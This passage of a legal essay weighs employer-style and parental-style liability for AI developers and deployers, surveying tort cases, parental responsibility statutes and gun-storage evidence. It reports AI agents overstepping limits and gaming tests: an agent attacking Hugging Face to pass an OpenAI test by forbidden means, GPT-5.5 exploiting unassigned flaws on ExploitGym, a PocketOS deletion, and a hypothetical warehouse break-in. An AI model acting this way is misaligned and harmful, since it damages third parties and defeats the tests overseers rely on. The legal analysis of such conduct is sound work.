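Ramakrishnan disagrees that AI agents lack intentions. He thinks an agent that can pursue ends in service of its goals can have an intention in the relevant sense, even if it is not conscious. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, avoid the question of what an AI system is. They propose factors for deciding when a court should treat the system's conduct as intentional for a specific legal purpose. They would attribute that conduct to people or institutions without making the system a legal person. Under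 any of these views, a court could treat the warehouse break-in as deliberate.

A court that finds the agent's conduct deliberate might still excuse a careful company. Where the law requires knowledge, recklessness or purpose from a human, Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the AI acted reasonably, which is close to ordinary negligence. They compare a chatbot that accuses a real person of invented crimes to a defectively designed product rather than a careless journalist.

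This fits awkwardly with their principle that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human with an AI. If the wholesaler's human booking clerk hacked a warehouse to get a slot, the wholesaler could be liable however careful it had been. If an AI agent did the same, a wholesaler that had taken reasonable care might owe nothing.

*Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by the legal scholars Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner, proposes something closer to true employer's liability. They would give an algorithm that carries out a delegated task a limited legal status as an assistant, so that its decisions could count as breaches of duty. Whoever delegated the task would then be liable for those breaches, even without being at fault. They would use a compensation fund instead when the harm comes from many interconnected systems and nobody can single out one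 decision.

Courts could adopt some of these ideas for ordinary torts without new legislation. They have less freedom with a criminal statute that requires intent, which is why the Hawley-Murphy bill would amend the hacking law.

### When is an agent careless?

Deciding whether an agent was negligent is harder than calling a break-in wrongful. Ramakrishnan considers comparing an AI's error rate with that of competent humans, such as doctors making the same diagnosis. But if nearly all doctors come to rely on that AI, the comparison becomes circular, because the doctors' error rate will reflect the AI's own errors. For a general-purpose assistant that runs a house and accidentally burns it down, there may be no comparable human.

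He also thinks the agent's behaviour can be the wrong thing to judge. Suppose a model tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is edible. If the model made the answer up, a court might call the model negligent. If it took the answer from a bad database the developer had connected, the model may have behaved reasonably, so there would be no wrong by the model for the developer to answer for. The developer could still be liable for its own negligence, but it would be odd to add liability for the model's behaviour in only one of these cases.

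Employer-style liability could lead developers to make models that look careful, even if another precaution worked better. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that can prevent dangerous misuse either by training the model to refuse suspicious requests or by verifying customers' identities. Employer-style liability would favour training, even if identity checks were more effective.

These are serious objections to making companies answer for an agent's carelessness. They matter less for hacking and fraud, because a booking agent clearly shouldn't break into a warehouse's computers, whatever its error rate.

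### Can an agent go off duty?

Lior thinks everything an AI agent does falls within the scope of its work. Humans create agents to carry out tasks, so agents "have no frolics to engage in", even when they are misaligned. Ramakrishnan gives the counterexample of an agent sent to buy party supplies that, while browsing, starts an unrelated conversation with a stranger and defrauds them. He thinks a court would have to stretch the existing rule a long way to treat the fraud as part of the agent's job.

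The best-known incidents are easier to classify:

| Incident | What was the agent doing? | Within the scope of its work? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Trying to pass OpenAI's test by forbidden means | Probably |
| False murder tip | Carrying out a task on a page Anthropic had given it | Yes |
| PocketOS deletion | Fixing a credentials problem during its assigned work | Yes |
| Australian fitness class | Allegedly getting the place its user wanted | Yes |

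OpenAI could argue that its agents were only trying to improve their own scores, like an employee who cheats to earn a bonus, but models were already known to find unexpected routes through the test, ExploitGym. Voss notes that GPT-5.5 captured 210 hidden codes on it, 90 of which didn't count because the model had used a different flaw from the assigned one. OpenAI staff co-wrote the paper that reported this in May, two months before the attack.

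Ramakrishnan's shopping agent shows that Lior's claim about agents is too strong, but there is another reason to agree with her result. If a court decides that the nightclub's bouncer was acting outside the job, the victim can still sue the bouncer, whereas the victim of an AI agent can't sue the agent. A court could therefore reasonably define an agent's job more broadly than a person's.

### Which company is the employer?

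A human assistant usually takes orders from one employer. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that an AI agent follows its user's instructions within limits set by its developer. A deployer often adds its own instructions.

Courts have faced a similar question when one company lends a worker to another. In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour authority hired out a crane and its driver to a firm that was loading a ship. The driver carelessly injured a man. Under the hire contract, the driver counted as the loading firm's employee, but the House of Lords held the harbour authority liable. The loading firm could tell the driver what to lift, but not how to work the crane, and the accident happened because of how he worked it.

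In the warehouse example, the developer resembles the harbour authority. The wholesaler tells the agent which slots to book, and the deployer decides which systems it can reach, but neither taught it to hack when it gets stuck. Under the borrowed-employee rule, the developer would therefore be responsible for harm that originates in training. The deployer would be responsible if it had retrained the model or written the instruction that caused the harm, much as the loading firm would have been responsible if it had ordered the driver to swing a load over a crowd.

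The comparison depends on whether the developer has kept any control. The harbour authority still paid the driver and could dismiss him. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can still update or withdraw it, but one that publishes its model for anyone to download usually can't. Ramakrishnan compares the second kind of developer to a charity that gives a young person job training and isn't liable for what that person later does while working for someone else. The deployer might then have to pay alone for a tendency it didn't create. Developers would also have a reason to publish models they didn't want to be liable for.

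English courts have accepted since 2005 that two companies can both be liable for the same worker. Lior would similarly treat several companies as joint principals, each liable for the whole loss, if they controlled the agent together. She would look for whoever can most influence the agent through monitoring, supervision and guidance. Early in an agent's development that is often the developer, but she expects operators and owners to qualify more often as agents become widespread. She told Axios that leading AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, while companies that host or deploy models may deserve a share.

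Schneier would hold the deployer responsible first, because he considers AI agents to be agents of whoever deploys them. That is a good rule for a company's own chatbot or booking clerk. It is less convincing when a small business has bought a widely used agent and had no way to discover its tendency to hack.

Treating an ordinary consumer as an employer would usually be harsh. A taxi passenger chooses the destination but doesn't pay for the driver's accidents, and the man who wanted a fitness class had about as much control over how his agent worked. He might still become liable through ratification. Frankfurt Kurnit explains that a court may treat someone who knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act as having authorised it. If he learned how the agent had got his place and went to the class anyway, the person who lost the booking could argue that he had ratified what it did.

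### What the courts have done so far

The decisions that people most often cite for holding companies responsible for their AI don't treat the AI as an employee.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is weak support for making a careful company pay for an agent's hacking. The tribunal held Air Canada liable for its own negligence because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so it didn't need to decide whether a chatbot can commit a wrong. The law firm Jones Walker describes the case as a consumer dispute over misleading information and notes that it doesn't bind American courts.

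The German court that ruled against Google in June 2026 instead treated its AI search summaries as Google's own statements, calling them "above all an expression of Google's business activities", according to Schneier. It therefore did not have to find that an employee had done wrong or that anyone had made a careless decision in training. If courts extended this reasoning from words to actions, a company could be directly liable for whatever its agent did in the course of business. But Google chose to offer the summaries as a service, so the reasoning fits less well when an agent does something its company never offered to do, such as hacking strangers.

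*Mobley v. Workday* rests on agency, although the agent was a company. Workday supplies employers with AI tools that screen job applicants, and Derek Mobley alleges that the tools discriminated against him. A federal court in California let his claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of its customers, the employers. American anti-discrimination laws can apply to an employer's agents as well as the employer, so Workday could be directly liable.

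*Mobley* could matter to developers whose models take over work their customers used to do. But the ruling only let the case continue, and it depends on the wording of discrimination laws, so it doesn't establish that a developer is liable whenever its model harms a stranger.

### What employer-style liability would add

Employer-style liability would be most useful to people who lose only money. They usually can't recover those losses under negligence law, but they can often sue for intentional wrongs such as fraud. Ramakrishnan imagines an agent that defrauds a stranger because its user told it to keep an online business profitable. The stranger would probably have no negligence claim against the developer, even if the developer was careless.

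He compares the developer's position under current law to that of a stock trader whose parrot escapes and starts talking about the markets. Somebody who buys shares on the parrot's advice and loses money can't sue the trader. That seems right, but it seems wrong to treat a careless developer's fraudulent agent the same way. A shopper wrongly locked in by a shop's AI security system faces the same gap, because the law generally protects people from deliberate false imprisonment but not from the negligent kind.

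Ramakrishnan accepts that employer-style liability could fill much of this gap, but he would rather expand negligence liability. Employer-style liability would miss a testing firm that failed to notice a model's tendency to commit fraud, or a supplier of bad training data, because neither is plausibly the agent's employer. He would require developers to take care to prevent economic and emotional harm when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. If the model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, he would also let a claimant take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness.

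His version would help the person who lost the fitness class, because they could point to the break-in without having to explain how the company trained the model. But a developer that convinced the jury it had taken reasonable care would still win, whereas under employer-style liability it would have to pay.

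## Do laws that make parents pay reduce youth offending?

Almost every American state has parental liability statutes, which make parents pay when their children damage property or hurt others, even if the parents tried hard to prevent it. If these statutes led parents to supervise better and children to offend less, that would be some evidence that liability without fault changes how people raise, or train, whoever does the harm. But hardly anybody has tested whether they have these effects.

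### The traditional rule

Under the common law, the rules that English and American judges built up case by case, parents pay for a child's wrong only if they were at fault themselves. Frankel (1977), in *Parental Liability for a Child's Tortious Acts*, describes a father who left a golf club on the lawn, where his young son played with it and accidentally injured a friend. A Connecticut court dismissed the claim against the father in 1955 because it didn't think a golf club was dangerous enough to make leaving it out negligent.

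Parents can be liable if they give a child something dangerous, such as a rifle, or if they order or approve the harmful act. Otherwise, the victim usually has to prove poor supervision. Under section 316 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which the American Law Institute published in 1965, parents must take reasonable care to control a child if they have reason to know that they can, and if they know, or should know, that control is necessary and that they have an opportunity to exercise it.

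The second condition defeats many claims. In *Parsons v. Smithey* (1973), a 14-year-old boy in Arizona attacked a woman and her daughter with a hammer. His parents knew he had thrown rocks at a stranger who refused his order to undress, and that he had forced his way into a classmate's home and shoved her around. His counsellors had recommended psychiatric treatment. The court still held that a reasonable parent would not have concluded that he could commit such a vicious attack.

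How broadly a court describes the danger can affect whether parents are liable, as it can in a negligence claim against an AI developer. If the Arizona court had asked whether the boy was likely to be violent towards women, the parents would probably have lost. Courts usually look for a habit of similar conduct. A New York court said in 1966 that parents are negligent if they fail to take reasonable measures against "a definite type of harmful conduct", but not just because their child is generally incorrigible.

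Parents may not be liable even when they know of a child's dangerous habit. In a 1965 New Jersey case, a mother knew that her son kept throwing sticks and stones at other children before he injured a playmate with a metal rod. The court excused her because she had warned and punished him, although this hadn't worked. Children rarely have money, so victims in cases like these usually get nothing.

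### What the American statutes changed

Hawaii made parents liable by statute in 1846, more than a century before it became a state. In 1957 only fourteen states had such a law, and thirteen of them had passed it in the previous six years. Frankel puts the number at forty-six by the 1970s. By the mid-1990s only New Hampshire and New York had no civil liability statute, according to the US Justice Department's juvenile justice office, OJJDP.

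A typical statute makes parents pay without proof that they were careless, but only if the victim shows that the child acted wilfully or maliciously. That condition excludes a great deal of harm. In a 1972 Michigan case, a 17-year-old girl took a woman's car for a joyride and crashed it. The owner couldn't recover under the statute because she couldn't prove that the girl had damaged the car on purpose.

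Most statutes also cap what parents pay. Phillips's *Paying the Price for Our Children's Torts* gives the 2004 limits as $1,000 in Alabama and $5,000 in Mississippi, plus court costs. Idaho's limit was $2,500, according to *The Historical, Jurisprudential, and Empirical Wisdom of Parental Responsibility Laws* (Brank and Scott, 2012). Hawaii has no cap, and *Parent Liability Child's Act* notes that the state's law covers a child's negligence as well as deliberate harm.

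Suppose a 13-year-old breaks a shop's windows, and replacing them costs $8,000. Leaving aside court costs, the shop could recover these amounts from careful parents:

| State | If the child broke them deliberately | If the child was only careless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alabama | $1,000 | Nothing |
| Idaho | $2,500 | Nothing |
| Mississippi | $5,000 | Nothing |
| Hawaii | $8,000 | $8,000 |

Frankel describes a typical limit on parents' liability of about $300 in the 1970s, and OJJDP gives an average of $4,100 in the 1990s. The limits can add up when several of a parent's children take part. In an Ohio case, a $250 limit became $1,000 because four of the same parent's children were involved.

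The caps exist partly for constitutional reasons. In 1971 Georgia's supreme court struck down an uncapped statute because it made parents liable regardless of mitigating circumstances. The court distinguished the statute from capped laws that other courts had upheld, seeing it as a way to compensate victims rather than penalize parents. The legislature responded by adding a $500 cap.

A cap on civil damages doesn't always protect parents. In 2005 a Michigan court upheld an order requiring a couple to pay more than $700,000 after their son vandalised a high school and set fires in it. The order was for restitution, which a court can impose in a juvenile or criminal case, and the restitution law had no cap.

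### France and Germany

The French Civil Code originally made parents liable unless they could show that they had been unable to prevent the child's act. In practice, French courts presumed that the parents had been careless but let them prove otherwise. Louisiana, a former French colony, borrowed the rule but removed that defence. In an 1885 case there, a six-year-old hit a girl in the eye with a firework, and the court held his father liable even though the boy was too young to be at fault.

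France's highest court for civil cases, the Cour de cassation, removed the same defence in 1997. In the *Bertrand* case, a 12-year-old on a bicycle had collided with a motorcyclist, and the court held that careful parenting did not excuse the father. Only the victim's own fault or *force majeure*, an outside event that nobody could have foreseen or resisted, could do so. Under later rulings, parents can be liable even if the child did nothing wrong.

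When a child causes harm, section 832 of the German Civil Code presumes that the parents failed to supervise the child properly and that this failure caused the harm. Parents can avoid liability by disproving either point. In 2012 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered the case of a 13-year-old who had illegally shared music online after his parents told him not to. The court held that forbidding it was normally enough supervision for a child who generally obeyed his parents, and that they didn't have to check his computer unless they had a specific reason to suspect him.

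If the child who broke the shop's windows lived in France, the shop could collect the full cost from his parents. In Germany it could do so unless the parents proved that they had supervised him properly. Under American common law, the shop would have to prove that they hadn't. The German and American rules depend on roughly the same fact, but under the German rule the parents lose if nobody can establish what happened at home.

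Comparing youth crime in France and Germany would reveal very little about which liability rule works better, because the two countries also differ in policing, schools and how they record offences.

### How paying could change a family's behaviour

The hope behind these laws is that parents will supervise their children more. In 2009 Sweden's justice minister, Beatrice Ask, proposed making parents pay up to 8,000 kronor, then about $1,140, when their child committed a crime. At the time, Swedish parents were liable only if a court found them negligent. "You can't, as a mother, say, 'I had no idea,'" Ask said, according to The Local's *'Make parents pay for children's crimes'* (2009).

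Economically, the incentive depends on three numbers:

Parents' expected saving = drop in the probability of harm × chance that the victim collects × amount the parents would owe

Suppose closer supervision would cut the chance of the broken windows from 5% to 2% a year, and half of victims collect. With Alabama's cap of $1,000, supervision saves the parents 3% × 50% × $1,000, or $15 a year, which is less than the price of one evening with a babysitter. With no cap, as in Hawaii, it saves them $120. Supervision prevents an expected loss of $240, so even parents in Hawaii would have less financial reason to supervise than is best for society.

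Ask thought the bill was big enough to send parents a signal about their responsibilities, even if it wasn't large. That could work, but only if parents hear about the law before their child breaks something, and many may not. MSUToday (2017) describes a study by Cavanagh and Cauffman of 324 boys, aged 13 to 17, facing their first charges for low- to moderate-level offences. The researchers concluded that parents need to learn more about the juvenile justice system, including their own role in it. Parents whose children have never been in court probably know even less than these boys' mothers did.

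A teenager who gets on well with his parents and thinks about consequences might also behave better to avoid costing the family money. But teenagers are poor at controlling their impulses, as the psychologist Colleen Sbeglia told Knowable Magazine, and by their mid-teens they can be quite independent. These laws can also do little to change the behavior of parents who already supervise their children as much as they can.

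Liability also has less effect on parents who have no money or are insured. A family with no savings may be unable to pay damages, like a small company facing a huge claim. French home insurance commonly covers the family's liability, and French law requires such cover to include harm the child caused deliberately. The insurer then pays the victim, and the parents may bear little of the cost.

Sbeglia explains how making parents pay could backfire. A single mother who owes several hundred dollars may take extra shifts, leaving her less time to watch her son, and the debt may damage their relationship. She cites a study that followed 317 mothers and their sons for two and a half years after the boys' first arrest. Boys who had better relationships with their mothers were less likely to reoffend. The study wasn't about fines, so it supports only the part of her argument that links these relationships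 to reoffending.

### The evidence is thin

The simplest test, comparing delinquency rates in states with and without these laws, couldn't settle whether they reduce offending. States may pass such laws because vandalism is already high, so an effective law could appear to increase delinquency. Wealthier or more rural states might also have less delinquency for reasons unrelated to the laws.

Geis and Binder (1991), in *Sins of Their Children*, called the then-recent laws an inadequate and often vicious approach to delinquency. They objected that the laws take money and liberty from parents based on an unprovable assumption that the threat of a civil or criminal case changes how parents behave. Calling the assumption unprovable seems too pessimistic, because a good study could test it.

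A law also can't do much if officials don't enforce it. *An Empirical Study of Parental Responsibility Laws* (Harris, 2006) examined enforcement in Oregon, and Brank and Scott cite it when they call American enforcement "inconsistent at best". Harris concludes that the laws give politicians an easy way to avoid serious efforts to help teenagers and their parents.

Silverton, Oregon, had a local law that let officials cite parents for their children's misconduct. The Spokesman-Review reported that the mayor said the law was working because no parent had been cited for a couple of months after the first citations. But citations depend on what the police decide to pursue as well as on what children do. So short a period without citations in a small town could also be chance, and the mayor didn't compare Silverton with anywhere else.

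Brank and Scott found no sound, widespread research on whether parental responsibility laws work. They point out that parents' influence on their children doesn't prove that punishing parents helps. Good teaching also affects exam results, but that doesn't mean a university should cut professors' pay whenever students fail. In one study they describe, even an intensive probation programme designed to improve parent-child relationships didn't significantly improve the main measures of those relationships.

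Sbeglia reached a similar conclusion more than a decade later. For a review published in 2024, she and her colleagues planned to survey the research on how these sanctions affect families, but they found little. She attributes the shortage to poor county records, differences in enforcement and inconsistent definitions. For example, some places have defined truancy as missing more than 10% of school days, while others have used vague terms such as "excessive absenteeism".

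#### What a better study would look like

States passed their laws at different times, so researchers could compare changes in offending between states with and without a new law. Suppose vandalism falls from 20 to 17 cases per 1,000 teenagers in states that have just passed a law, and from 19 to 17 in states that haven't. The rate in the first group would probably have fallen by two without the law, so the law's estimated effect is a reduction of one case per 1,000.

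The estimate is only reliable if the two groups of states would have followed similar trends without the laws. Researchers can check whether their trends were similar before the laws passed. The rapid spread of the statutes after 1950 should have provided plenty of comparisons, but no such study of the civil statutes appears to exist. The records from those years may be too poor, and with caps of a few hundred dollars, the effect might be too small to detect.

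Brank and Scott suggest experiments instead. In Jacksonville, Florida, a court could fine parents $100 when a child broke the curfew, or let them take a parenting class or do community service. If judges assigned these penalties at random, and gave some parents no penalty, researchers could compare what the children did next. This would test how penalties affect families already caught, but not whether the law deters everyone else, which is a large part of what legislators hope for.

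#### Sweden's reform

The most useful evaluation comes from Sweden, which adopted a version of Ask's proposal in 2010. Parents with custody became liable for damage from their children's crimes even if they had supervised them properly. Their liability was capped at a fifth of an official price index amount for each claim. The reform was meant to emphasise parents' responsibility and thereby reduce youth crime. Rogowska (2020), in *En defekt lagstiftning?*, says the government pushed it through despite widespread criticism from the bodies it consulted.

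The government later asked the Swedish National Council for Crime Prevention (Brå) to evaluate the reform. Beutgen, Bogestam and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Parental liability to pay damages for children's criminal offences* that it was unlikely to have prevented crime as intended, and that it had caused problems for parents, courts and even the victims it was meant to help. Brå proposed two options, one of which was to end parents' primary liability.

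The Swedish evidence is closer to the question than the American evidence, because Sweden moved from a fault-based rule to a strict one. But the change applied to the whole country at once, so there were no Swedish regions under the old rule to compare. The evaluation's "unlikely" is also a weaker finding than a measured effect of zero. And the amounts were small, so we can't infer from it what a much larger bill would do.

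Legislators have kept passing such laws anyway. Seattle's Child reports that a recent New Jersey law makes parents liable when their child incites a public brawl that damages property. For the most serious offences, parents could face up to six months in jail.

### Laws about storing guns

The evidence is much better for child-access prevention laws, which deal only with keeping guns away from children. These laws let the authorities bring criminal charges against adults who give children unsupervised access to a gun, whether intentionally or by accident (The Trace, 2020). The Trace also cites a 2018 estimate that 4.6 million American children lived in homes with at least one loaded and unlocked gun.

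The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has repeatedly reviewed research on gun laws. For *The Gun Laws That Work, and the Gun Laws That Don't* (2022), its researchers searched thousands of articles about 18 kinds of law for studies that could credibly separate causes from correlations. They found that child-access laws reduce suicides and self-injuries among young people, as well as unintentional injuries and deaths. Only 19 states had such laws at the time.

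RAND's conclusions have strengthened as more studies have appeared. *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) reported supportive evidence, RAND's highest rating, that the laws also reduce firearm homicides among young people. RAND's newest review, of studies published from 1995 through 2024, gives the same rating for suicides, unintentional shootings and homicides, according to We Are The Mighty. No other policy in that review had stronger or more consistent effects.

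These gun-storage laws are easier to study than parental liability laws because states passed them at different times and a gun death is much more likely to enter official records than a broken window. They also don't depend on parents changing their child's character, because a locked gun is harder to use even for a child who is angry, impulsive or secretive.

A parent can obey a gun-storage law by buying a lock and using it. Parents with a general duty to raise a law-abiding child have no such obvious step, and may find out only after the harm that they did too little. The comparison suggests that liability works better when people know which precaution to take, but it doesn't prove this, because gun-storage laws also carry criminal penalties, while the civil statutes usually lead to a modest bill. Some parents may also start locking up their guns because publicity about the law alerts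 them to the danger, not because they fear prosecution.

Prosecutors can sometimes punish dangerous carelessness without a gun-storage law, but they need unusual evidence. In 2021 Ethan Crumbley, who was 15, shot four people dead at his school in Michigan, which had no storage law at the time. A court later convicted both his parents of involuntary manslaughter. Sbeglia thinks prosecutors succeeded partly because they had so many text messages and records of ignored calls. Under a storage law, they could have started with the much simpler question of whether the gun was locked away.

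## Is parental liability fair, and does it suit AI developers?

Even if making parents pay reduced offending, it could still be unfair, because some of those parents did nothing wrong. In Georgia in February 1970, for example, Doris Brady sent her twelve-year-old son Bruce to get a haircut. The barber shop was closed, so Bruce and a friend rode their bicycles around the car park, quarrelled with some younger boys and got into a fight. Bruce threw a piece of brick or stone, he said at nobody in particular. It seems to have hit ten-year-old Clark Lewless in the forehead, and he needed surgery.

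Clark's family sued Bruce, his mother and his uncle, Edward Corley. Georgia's statute required adults with custody and control of a child to pay without limit for the child's wilful acts, no matter how careful the adults had been.

### The case against making parents pay

Brady had only sent her son on an errand. People usually owe damages for something they did or failed to do, but this statute could make her liable just for being his mother.

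Parents also have limited control over teenagers, who are neither fully responsible adults nor completely dependent children. The city of Davenport, Iowa, cited a mother whose son was 6 feet 2 inches tall and stronger than she was. She had tried several ways to control him, and none had worked. She ended up taking a parenting class and paying for his drug rehabilitation.

The cost is hardest on people in Brady's position. She had separated from her husband, was training as a nurse, and was living with her sister's family because she had nowhere else to go. Her husband paid child support, but the statute didn't apply to him because he didn't have custody. A law that makes whichever parent has custody pay for the harm will often fall on single mothers.

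A $5,000 judgment could equal several months' rent for a poor family but would only inconvenience a wealthy one. Victims are more likely to sue wealthier parents, presumably because those parents can pay. But *Helicopter Parents and the Law* (2012) summarises work by the legal scholar Elizabeth Porter, who argues that courts have consistently shielded wealthier parents from common-law claims.

The main reply is that victims are blameless too. Clark was ten, and he may only have been watching the fight. If Brady doesn't pay for his surgery, his family has to, and they are no more to blame than she is. Parents have some influence over what their child does, which is a good reason to make them pay, though a weaker one if they can't afford it.

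The usual compromise is to cap what parents owe. Eve Brank, a psychologist who studies these laws, says in the University of Florida's *UF study* (2005) that victims won't get full compensation but will have "a very easy case to prove". A $500 cap would have saved Brady from ruin but left Clark's family with most of the bills.

### Can the law make blameless parents pay?

In *Corley v. Lewless* (1971), the Supreme Court of Georgia unanimously decided that the state couldn't make parents liable for their children's acts simply because they were parents, at least under a statute with no cap on damages. The court held that the law would "compel payment without fault" and so deprive Brady and Corley of their property without due process. Corley had been working in New York at the time of the fight. The ruling left Clark with, at most, a claim against Bruce.

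Most courts have disagreed. Georgia's own court reviewed the replacement statute in *Hayward v. Ramick* (1982), a case about two 15-year-olds who had burgled a house. It upheld the law, which had a $500 cap, and admitted that its earlier decision "stands alone". It asked only whether making parents pay was a rational way to reduce delinquency. There is very little evidence that the law works, but that test doesn't require any.

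A cap does not seem to resolve the constitutional problem. If taking $10,000 from a blameless parent is unconstitutional, taking $500 should be too. In *Distinctive Printing & Packaging v. Cox* (1989), the Supreme Court of Nebraska pointed out that Georgia's judges had never explained why a cap mattered. There, a printing company sought $178,495.94 from the parents of boys who had allegedly set fire to its property. Nebraska's statute had no cap on property damage, and the court upheld it as a reasonable way to compensate victims as well as control delinquency.

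For personal injuries, the same statute covered only medical bills, up to $1,000. Parents might therefore owe $20,000 for a burnt shed but only $1,000 for a fractured skull. Justice Grant dissented, partly because he saw no rational basis for this difference.

The Nebraska court relied on its earlier decision upholding a law that made truck rental companies liable, without limit, for their customers' negligent driving. A truck rental company is more like an AI developer than a parent is, because it supplies a machine for money and the customer decides where it goes. So if a legislature made AI companies liable without fault, a due process challenge would probably fail in most states.

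### What the public thinks

Americans tend to hold parents responsible without wanting to punish them. In November 1999, Brank and Victoria Weisz used a Gallup telephone survey of 988 people to ask who, besides the teenager, is most responsible when a teenager commits a crime. Of the respondents, 69% named parents, 22% peers and 9% the media. But few supported blaming and punishing only the parents. Brank suspects that some respondents were thinking of prison and fines.

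People may feel differently about compensation. In a 1954 Gallup poll, 86% agreed that parents should be financially responsible for property damage their children cause. Attitudes could have changed in the 45 years between the polls, though it would also be reasonable to think that parents should pay for a broken window but not go to jail for it.

In *The sins of the child* (2020), Aizpurúa, Applegate and colleagues gave each of 662 American students a short description of an offence, with details such as the offender's age chosen at random. The students placed substantial responsibility on parents for dealing with the child. They thought training the parents was important but showed little support for punishing them.

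In an earlier study that Aizpurúa and colleagues review, people held parents of nine-year-olds more responsible than parents of teenagers, but didn't distinguish between parents of 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds. In another study, support for parental responsibility fell sharply when researchers described specific cases instead of asking general questions. Some of this leniency probably comes from sympathy for families, so it is weak evidence of how people would want to treat a technology company.

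### Is a developer like a parent?

Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that researchers build a "child-machine" and teach it. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, bases a legal argument on a similar comparison. Machine learning always needs a goal, and people choose it. Hilbert compares the developer's choice of goal to parents' basic choices about language and values, and the training that follows to upbringing and schooling. A deployer's instructions are like school rules, and a user's prompt is like an order from a coach or a friend. In his account, whoever oversees the agent in use has to correct it when something goes wrong. He holds each party responsible for its own part, and for more of the harm if it intended something close to the result or should have foreseen harm of that kind.

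Hilbert also compares a model to a die with a vast number of sides. The maker weights the die but does not decide how it lands. By this reasoning, OpenAI would be responsible for any training that made cheating more likely, even though nobody there chose Hugging Face as a target.

But tracing a tendency to someone's choice doesn't show that the choice was careless. Much of what a child does also traces back to its parents' choices, and that alone is a poor reason to make the parents pay for the harm it causes. The case for holding developers liable depends more on how they differ from parents.

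Developers have far more control over how a model's character forms than parents have over a child's. They choose the data and the rewards, and they can train two versions of a model and discard the worse one, whereas parents can't choose a child's genes or most of his friends. Even so, Anthropic compared two versions of Mythos 5 and later regretted its choice of which one to release.

Developers can also learn much more than parents can about dangerous tendencies. The Arizona parents whose son attacked two people with a hammer knew of only a few alarming incidents. Anthropic could rerun one decision many times and count how often its model refrained. Hilbert thinks parents should know whether their child needs glasses before the child cycles to school, and a developer should know whether its model makes things up before anyone trusts it with a credit card.

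It is fairer to charge a company for damage its AI model causes than to charge parents for damage their child causes, because the company earns money from the model and most people don't have children to make money. Liability might also usefully make a company delay a risky model, but a law that discouraged parenthood would be harmful because society needs people to have children.

The number of copies matters too, because a model, unlike a child, can run in thousands of places at once. Suppose 1,000 businesses use the warehouse booking agent, and everyone takes the precautions that negligence law requires. Each business still has a 0.1% chance a year of spoiling $2 million of a stranger's food, so on average one will do so every year. The developer can't know which, but it can predict the cost and add $2,000 to each customer's yearly price. A parent has no customers to share the cost with,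 although insurance can help.

The objections about weak control and hardship therefore mostly don't apply to a wealthy company that trains models for profit. The objection about fault remains, since the company may have been as careful as anyone could ask. But it is weaker than it was for Brady, because the developer sells its product knowing that it will occasionally harm strangers, while Brady had no reason to expect a fight when she sent her son for a haircut.

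Choi, who would rather rely on negligence, objects to comparing developers with parents because it draws attention away from the people who built the system. Hilbert's version avoids much of this problem because he lists the human choices at each stage. In ordinary use, though, the comparison could easily mislead a jury, because people accept that a child can turn out badly despite a good upbringing. A developer, unlike a parent, has records of its decisions about rewards, data and testing, and the jury should ask to see them if the developer claims that its model turned out badly despite good training.

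### Small developers and open weights

The objections are stronger when the developer is small. Suppose a three-person company retrains somebody else's model and sells it as a booking agent. It didn't form most of the model's character, may not be able to afford thousands of tests, and could go bankrupt if it had to pay for one warehouse of spoiled food. A company that only rents out the servers has even less influence, and is more like Bruce's uncle, who was sued because the boy lived in his house.

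Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. They give up control over the model and may earn nothing from it. Hilbert cites audits that found open models less safe than closed ones, but he thinks the difference may be intentional, and that open models can help when closed ones refuse a request on safety grounds. If the publisher gives adequate warnings, he would shift more of the responsibility to the people who deploy and use the model.

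That is hard on third parties, who never see the warnings. The publisher also differs from a parent whose child has left home, because it decided when to give up control and could have done more testing first. A fairer rule would hold the publisher to the same standard as other developers for everything it did before publication, and expect much less of it afterwards.

### When does a model grow up?

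*Whodunit?* (Pearson, 2026) describes parents' liability as shrinking while the child matures and ending when the child becomes a full legal person. An AI model isn't a legal person, so by that test its developer would be responsible indefinitely. Pearson rejects the comparison anyway. He would rather shield merely careless users from liability, but not those who misuse AI recklessly or deliberately.

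In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) used the same comparison to argue that developers' responsibility does end. He argued that blaming programmers for what a truly autonomous weapon does would be like blaming parents for what their children do once the children have left their care. He was writing about responsibility for war crimes, and he thought it would also be unfair to blame the commanding officer or the machine.

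Applied to compensation, that reasoning would leave the victim with nothing. The law can stop holding parents liable when a child grows up because the victim can then sue the grown child. Once a model is out of its developer's hands, the victim has no one to sue in the developer's place unless the law makes someone else liable.

Parental liability ends when a child reaches the age of majority, and a model's release would be a bad equivalent. The harmful tendency is already in the model at release, and most of the people it could hurt haven't encountered the model yet. Ending liability then would also give developers a reason to release models early. Choi similarly worries that product liability, by judging a product separately from its makers, may encourage AI companies to release models and disclaim whatever happens next.

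Handing the model to a deployer is more like sending a child to school. The school must supervise the child but isn't responsible for how the parents raised him. So, as with a borrowed employee, the developer should still be liable for the agent's readiness to hack.

Further training by another company is the best candidate for an equivalent of growing up, because it can change the model's character. Hilbert would reduce the developer's liability if someone downstream removes the model's safeguards. But teaching the booking agent the names of new warehouses shouldn't count. A court could test the original and retrained models in the same simulation. If the original hacked a warehouse in 20 of 1,000 runs and the retrained model did so in 200, the retraining would account for nine tenths of the retrained model's risk. If both did so in 200, the developer should remain responsible.

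In *Nature, Nurture, or Neither?*, Shrestha would have courts weigh whether the manufacturer or the user had more influence on an autonomous AI's decision when its own judgment causes harm, instead of applying a fixed cut-off. Courts could then hold either, both or neither liable. This would suit agents that learn a lot from their users. But companies would struggle to predict the result, and a finding that neither was liable would leave the loss with the victim.

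### Three possible rules

Parental liability suggests three rules for developers. The table shows what the owners of $2 million of spoiled food would recover from the developer under each of these rules, and under ordinary negligence and strict liability. In the table, a careless developer has skipped a training fix that would have prevented the accident, and the cap is $500,000.

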